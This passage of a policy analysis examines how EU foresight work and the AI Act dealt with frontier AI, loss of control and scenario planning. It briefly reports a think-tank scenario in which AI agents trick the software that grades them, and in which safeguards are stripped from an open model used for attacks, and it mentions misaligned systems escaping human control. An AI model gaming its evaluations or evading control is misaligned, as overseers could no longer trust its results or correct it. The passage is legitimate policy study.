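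*JRC science for EU technological sovereignty* (Di Girolamo and Kotsev, 2026), which summarises the research that informed the Commission's Technological Sovereignty Package, also emphasises the EU's current technological dependence. Its abstract covers reliance on foreign chip suppliers, the economic damage from recent shortages, cloud infrastructure and open-source software, but does not mention a foresight exercise.

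### The green and digital transitions

The 2022 Strategic Foresight Report was about how the green and digital transitions could support each other. The Commission again chose the subject first, announcing it in September 2021 in the questions and answers that accompanied the *2021 Strategic Foresight Report*.

The JRC again supplied the underlying study, *Towards a green & digital future*, which involved more than 200 participants. It used back-casting, which means starting from a desired future and working out what has to happen to reach it. That future came from the European Green Deal, the EU's plan to become climate-neutral by 2050. The study examined how digital technology could help or hinder progress towards it, and identified 14 requirements for the green and digital transitions to succeed together.

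Back-casting can reveal that a plan lacks skills, energy or public support, but it is poorly suited to testing whether the plan's goal is right, because it starts from that goal. The study's link to the 2022 Strategic Foresight Report is as clear as the 2021 link, since the foresight centre describes the study as the report's basis. That link is not evidence that the study influenced the 75% target, which was already more than a year old.

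By 2023 the emphasis had moved further from digital policy. The JRC developed four scenarios for a climate-neutral EU in 2050, each with its own pathway, and the Commission based that year's report on them. In the text republished by EU Monitor, the Commission presents open strategic autonomy as one of the benefits of a successful move to sustainability.

The JRC continued its work on autonomy, and in 2023 its EU Policy Lab published a set of reference scenarios on the EU's global standing in 2040, developed with an informal Commission working group on open strategic autonomy. The JRC recommends them for stress-testing current and future policies. They include "Storms" and "Struggling synergies", the futures from Stoermer's workshops, so the JRC turned its work on autonomy into a practical tool, though impact assessments show little sign of it.

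### From the AI Continent Action Plan to the latest reports

The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, published in April 2025, aims to build up Europe's own AI industry. Its most expensive element is a small number of AI Gigafactories, very large computing centres for training advanced models. The plan's concern with European capacity resembles the JRC's 2021 advice on digital sovereignty, but this is weak evidence of influence because the same concern appears throughout the White Paper, the Digital Compass and the industrial strategy.

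Five months later, the European Commission's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report praised the Gigafactories as a promising example of a "smart and strategic" approach. As with the Compass in 2021, the foresight report endorsed an existing policy.

The JRC published studies to accompany the reports of 2021 to 2023, but not the 2025 report. The Commission still cited the JRC's strategic autonomy report in 2025, but only to support the observation that many economies, including the EU, are pursuing autonomy for their economic security. It took the figure that three American companies control around 70% of the EU's cloud infrastructure from market research by the accounting firm BDO. The 2025 report's main passage on AI cited the World Health Organization, the International Energy Agency, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

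In 2021 the Commission's concerns about dependence were where Europeans' data was stored and who made their chips. In 2025 it also wanted "strategic autonomy" in AI research and in foundational models, the large models on which other companies build their products. It called for officials to stress-test EU and national policies for their effects on autonomy. The reference scenarios had been designed for that purpose in 2023.

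The Commission described the 2025 report as "transitional" and promised that a full foresight process, including alternative scenarios, would inform the reports from 2026 onward. It announced the 2026 report on 11 December 2025 and invited comments until 22 January, according to Europalov's *Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling*, a Norwegian summary of the initiative.

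## Frontier AI and catastrophic risk in the Commission's foresight

A more serious criticism than the neglect of ready-made scenarios is that EU foresight treated AI as a gradual change in markets and society. On this view, it left out the possibilities that AI could become far more capable within a few years, that people could lose control of it, and that someone could use it to kill very large numbers of people, for instance by designing a pathogen. These dangers come mainly from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

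Much of this argument appears in the Centre for Future Generations' *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, a press release from a Brussels think tank. The Centre objects to the “business-as-usual” assumptions it sees among “many European policymakers”. It warns that AI may speed up its own development, that today's safeguards may prove inadequate as models improve, and that a few companies could control infrastructure everyone else depends on. The press release gives no example of a foresight study that made these assumptions, does not name the JRC or the EU Policy Lab, and does not discuss mass-casualty attacks.

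The Centre has an interest in the matter, since it produces AI scenarios and wants governments to use more foresight. The Commission cited the Centre's work in its 2025 Strategic Foresight Report. Whether the criticism fits the Policy Lab depends on what the Lab and its JRC colleagues have published.

### “Loss of power by humans”

In the Joint Research Centre's pilot study *Risks on the Horizon* (2024), the Policy Lab identified 40 future risks for the EU. The Lab concluded that three of them could threaten humanity's existence on their own: environmental degradation, environmental disasters and “loss of power by humans”.

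The Lab's team began with 20 weak signals, which are early signs that something new may become important. They combined these in pairs to write ten fictional news stories from the future. More than 60 workshop participants then worked out the direct and indirect effects each change might have, and the risks and opportunities that would result.

In a Delphi survey, 92 people rated the scope and severity of each risk on scales devised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A risk counted as existential if it would affect all or almost all generations and would kill people or completely ruin their lives. For the risk of humans losing power, 53% of respondents chose the widest scope and 50% the highest severity. This risk met the definition more clearly than environmental disasters, for which respondents most often chose a narrower scope.

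The team chose not to ask how likely each risk was or when it might occur, arguing that very serious risks require preparation regardless. That is reasonable for disaster planning, but it leaves officials without an estimate of how long they have to prepare.

It is also unclear what the respondents were rating. The JRC placed loss of power in a group of risks called “End of dominance of humans”, which it attributed mainly to legal rights for animals and ecosystems and to dependence on technology, especially AI. The JRC wrote that AI could shift the balance of power if it surpassed human capabilities. It listed “a loss of control” among the threats, along with the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons, manipulation, discrimination and effects on jobs.

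The JRC did not develop the point about control further in that chapter. Most of the pathways it described to the end of human dominance involve animal rights, protected habitats, too much information and research budgets that favour green technology. AI appears in them mainly as a source of hidden bias in decisions. In its conclusions, the JRC illustrated the loss of human power with nature protection, which could make it harder to grow food, build houses and travel.

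Survey respondents received little context for each risk, and some found this difficult. Those who rated loss of power as existential may have been thinking of superhuman AI, of political representation for animals, or of both. One comment was that people could manage the risk because they could deactivate machines, but whether they could is disputed. When the EU Policy Lab announced *Risks on the Horizon* in July 2024, it called the risk "the loss of human autonomy". This is even vaguer, because people can also lose autonomy by relying too much on recommendations from a system that remains fully under control.

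The choice of weak signals helps to explain the result. The signals include technology for influencing dreams, materials made from fungi, mining on the Moon and the metaverse, but none concerns AI becoming more capable. Several describe events of 2022, so the team probably used material collected before ChatGPT came out that November. The list of 40 risks has a similar gap. It includes innovation that is too slow, which respondents rated as globally catastrophic, but not innovation that is too fast, although “inadequate regulations of emerging issues” comes close. Terrorism and armed conflict are on the list, but a biological attack planned with AI's help is not listed separately.

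The Policy Lab did consider loss of control, but it did not explain how control might be lost, which capabilities would make that possible, or what warning signs officials should look for.

The JRC defended the study's breadth by arguing that specialists can overlook connections between fields, but it acknowledged that a narrower exercise can go into more detail. The study lacked that detail on AI, and a second exercise on AI alone could have supplied it.

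### Advanced AI in later JRC reports

In the *Generative AI Outlook Report*, Abendroth Dias, Arias Cabarcos and colleagues (2025) paid much closer attention to what AI can do. Their report is a broad review by dozens of JRC scientists rather than a scenario exercise. It covers AI agents, which pursue goals and take actions with little supervision, and systems that generate scientific hypotheses and design experiments. They wrote that advances in reasoning suggest “a trajectory toward generalised intelligence”. The report is hard to reconcile with the claim that the JRC saw AI only as a slow change in markets.

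Their conclusions were more conventional. If an agent acts independently, they asked, who is responsible when something goes wrong, what does it mean to be an employee, and who owns what the agent creates? They advised the EU to assess, and possibly rethink, its rules on liability, employment and intellectual property. Courts can usually settle such questions after the event, but that would be little help if people could no longer stop or correct a system. The concerns in the executive summary are also close to current policy: productivity, jobs, skills, bias, disinformation and mental health.

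The Policy Lab returned to scenarios in *Futures of EU democracy* (Dujardin, Goran et al., 2026), which presents four scenarios of abrupt change as extremes rather than forecasts. In “Big Tech Power Grab”, technology companies turn into corporate states and sell political participation through tokens. In “AI-Facilitated Direct Democracy”, citizens make policy directly through AI systems, which risks mental overload and automated voting. In one of the other two scenarios, citizens withdraw into self-governed communities, and in the other, unelected experts take over executive functions.

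Dujardin and colleagues also wrote that power could become concentrated in AI-driven systems, as well as in companies and technocratic governments. This is closer to the concern about control than most of *Risks on the Horizon*, although the study is about democracy and would not be expected to cover engineered pathogens. Its scenarios show that the Lab is willing to imagine radical changes in who governs and how, but they do not explore the different levels of AI capability that the critics want scenarios to cover.

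### How general-purpose AI entered the Act

General-purpose AI is the clearest case of a development the Commission had not planned for. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no category for it. The proposal classified systems mainly by their intended purpose, such as sorting job applications, but a model that can write letters, produce code and answer chemistry questions has no single intended purpose.

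EU governments noticed the problem fairly early. In November 2021, the Slovenian presidency of the Council proposed an article on general-purpose systems, mainly to clarify that the Act would not cover them unless someone put them to a regulated use. The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 would have extended some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems. In June 2023, after ChatGPT had made foundation models famous, the European Parliament added duties for their developers.

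Negotiators agreed on the final approach in December 2023. All providers of general-purpose AI models have basic duties, such as documentation. Providers of models with “systemic risk” must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and these obligations began to apply a year later.

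*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) paraphrases the Act's definition of systemic risk as large-scale threats to entire societies or economies. The taxonomy draws on 86 papers and has 13 categories of risk, from environmental harm and structural discrimination to loss of control. The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, mention problems of control and the possibility that models could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain. They cite “international approaches” as the source of the attention to these risks.

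By the summer of 2024, the law already covered dangers that the Policy Lab's risk study, published that June, barely explored.

This history supports the critics up to a point. A scenario about ever larger models might have led Commission officials to ask how the Act would treat a system without a fixed purpose. But even a good scenario might not have changed the proposal, because regulating by intended purpose fitted the EU's existing product-safety law. Negotiators also raised the question in the ordinary course of their work, without any known foresight exercise, since the Slovenian text appeared a year before ChatGPT. The EU was lucky with the timing, too. If the Act had passed in 2022, the EU would have had to reopen it to add rules for models.

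The JRC became more directly involved once the rules existed. It released six studies of general-purpose AI by outside experts, according to its news item *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (14 October 2025). The JRC coordinated the work between September 2024 and June 2025 in close collaboration with the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The experts developed methods for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose and when it might pose systemic risk. They looked at computing power, generality, capabilities, behaviour, reach and risks. Their work informed the Commission's guidelines on which providers have obligations.

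This was technical work for applying the Act. The studies show that by 2025 the JRC was taking the risks of the most capable models seriously. They are not evidence that it had anticipated frontier AI, because the experts were working out how to measure categories that legislators had already created.

### Scenarios that vary the pace of progress

Foresight on advanced AI can be much more specific than *Risks on the Horizon*. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* (2025) has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether AI that automates AI research brings rapid gains or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop the most advanced systems. The outcomes range from a new “AI winter”, in which investment and enthusiasm collapse, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

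Even the slowest scenario, “Plateau”, includes serious danger. Developers run short of good training data, and agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. In one ending, a final, very large training run brings only modest gains, and people adapt to useful but limited tools. In the other, the run succeeds and a rival releases a similar model that anyone can download. Researchers remove its safeguards in December 2027, and criminals use it to attack companies and local governments. An official could test a policy on downloadable models against both endings, which is difficult to do with the JRC's general scenarios.

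The British government has built such scenarios into its own planning. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026, updates the Office's 2023 set, which departments have used to stress-test policies. Its five scenarios follow three paths for AI progress. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most of these tasks. If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them, and misaligned systems, which do not act as their developers intended, pose severe risks while competitors neglect safety.

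The Office does not estimate how likely each path is, but it states that AI could cause serious and “potentially even existential” harm if governments do not intervene. It adds that cyberattacks, scientific knowledge with dangerous uses, and systems operating outside human control could cause significant harm even if capabilities do not improve dramatically.

The Commission now has its own AI scenario study, written for its research and innovation policy. In *The futures of artificial intelligence*, Mehnert, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) present three scenarios and discuss “deep uncertainties” about how AI will develop. They accept that Europe's future in AI depends partly on technological breakthroughs. Their priorities are to act under uncertainty, become more competitive by adopting AI, and shape a distinct European approach. They emphasise the obstacles of fragmented markets, limited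 access to data, and shortages of skills and investment. This focus is sensible for research policy, but it differs from the British focus on what happens if AI systems stop acting as intended.

One way to judge the assumptions about pace is to measure the length of the tasks AI can complete on its own. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it, and reports the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. The Government Office for Science cites METR's figures for software engineering, which rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or a doubling about every three months.

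A rise that steep fits poorly with "Plateau", in which agents still struggle with long tasks and progress has largely levelled off by late 2026. But the figures end in February 2026, so they don't rule out a later slowdown. The British scenarios for slower progress remain possible because they describe 2030, but the trend would now have to change markedly for them to come true.

METR's measure comes largely from software tasks, and the Government Office for Science warns that it does not imply the same autonomy in other work. It also doesn't show whether a model will do what people want. Even so, it shows why relying on a single baseline is risky for AI policy. The AI Act took more than three years to pass, and at the rate of those two years, the length of task AI can handle would grow several thousandfold over a similar period. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, which is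 a reason to prepare for several speeds of progress. Commission impact assessments have so far prepared for only one, and they contain almost no scanning for emerging technologies.

### The case for nearer risks and better enforcement

The Commission's foresight arguably had its priorities about right. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked 29 European policymakers, academics, industry representatives, and think-tank and NGO staff about the future of AI governance. They used a Policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method that aims to bring out disagreements and policy options rather than produce a single forecast.

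In the first round, 36% of respondents expected AI to have transformative effects on society over the next two decades, while 18% expected extreme risks. Several respondents were more worried about harm in the near and medium term than about human extinction. When asked about risks to democratic societies, 55% were especially concerned about concentrated power, 46% about disinformation and 41% about discrimination by algorithms.

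Much the same subjects dominate the JRC's reports, so the JRC was probably reflecting what many European experts thought at the time. There is also a political reason to be cautious about more dramatic forecasts. Ojanen and colleagues point out that leading AI companies often talk of a race to artificial general intelligence, and that this language frequently serves as an argument against regulation.

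The survey is too small to settle the matter. The researchers invited 203 people and only 22 answered the first round, so the 36% and 18% represent about eight and four people. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry, so the survey leaves out most of the people who build the models. The answers also date from mid-2024, when METR's measure was still minutes rather than hours. Agreement among experts is a weak defence of a foresight unit in any case, because part of its job is to examine possibilities that most experts are not yet worried about.

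The panel's main conclusion is sounder. Respondents broadly agreed that whether AI regulation lasts will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce it than on its scope or technical details. This challenges the Commission's usual reliance on technology-neutral wording and regulatory sandboxes to keep laws up to date. It also partly matches the position of the Centre for Future Generations, which wants more technical expertise inside government as well as better foresight.

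The Act's scope still matters, however. The AI Office can demand evaluations of the most capable general-purpose AI models only because negotiators extended the Act to cover them. To use that power, it needs methods like those in the JRC's six studies and staff who can judge whether a provider's tests are any good.
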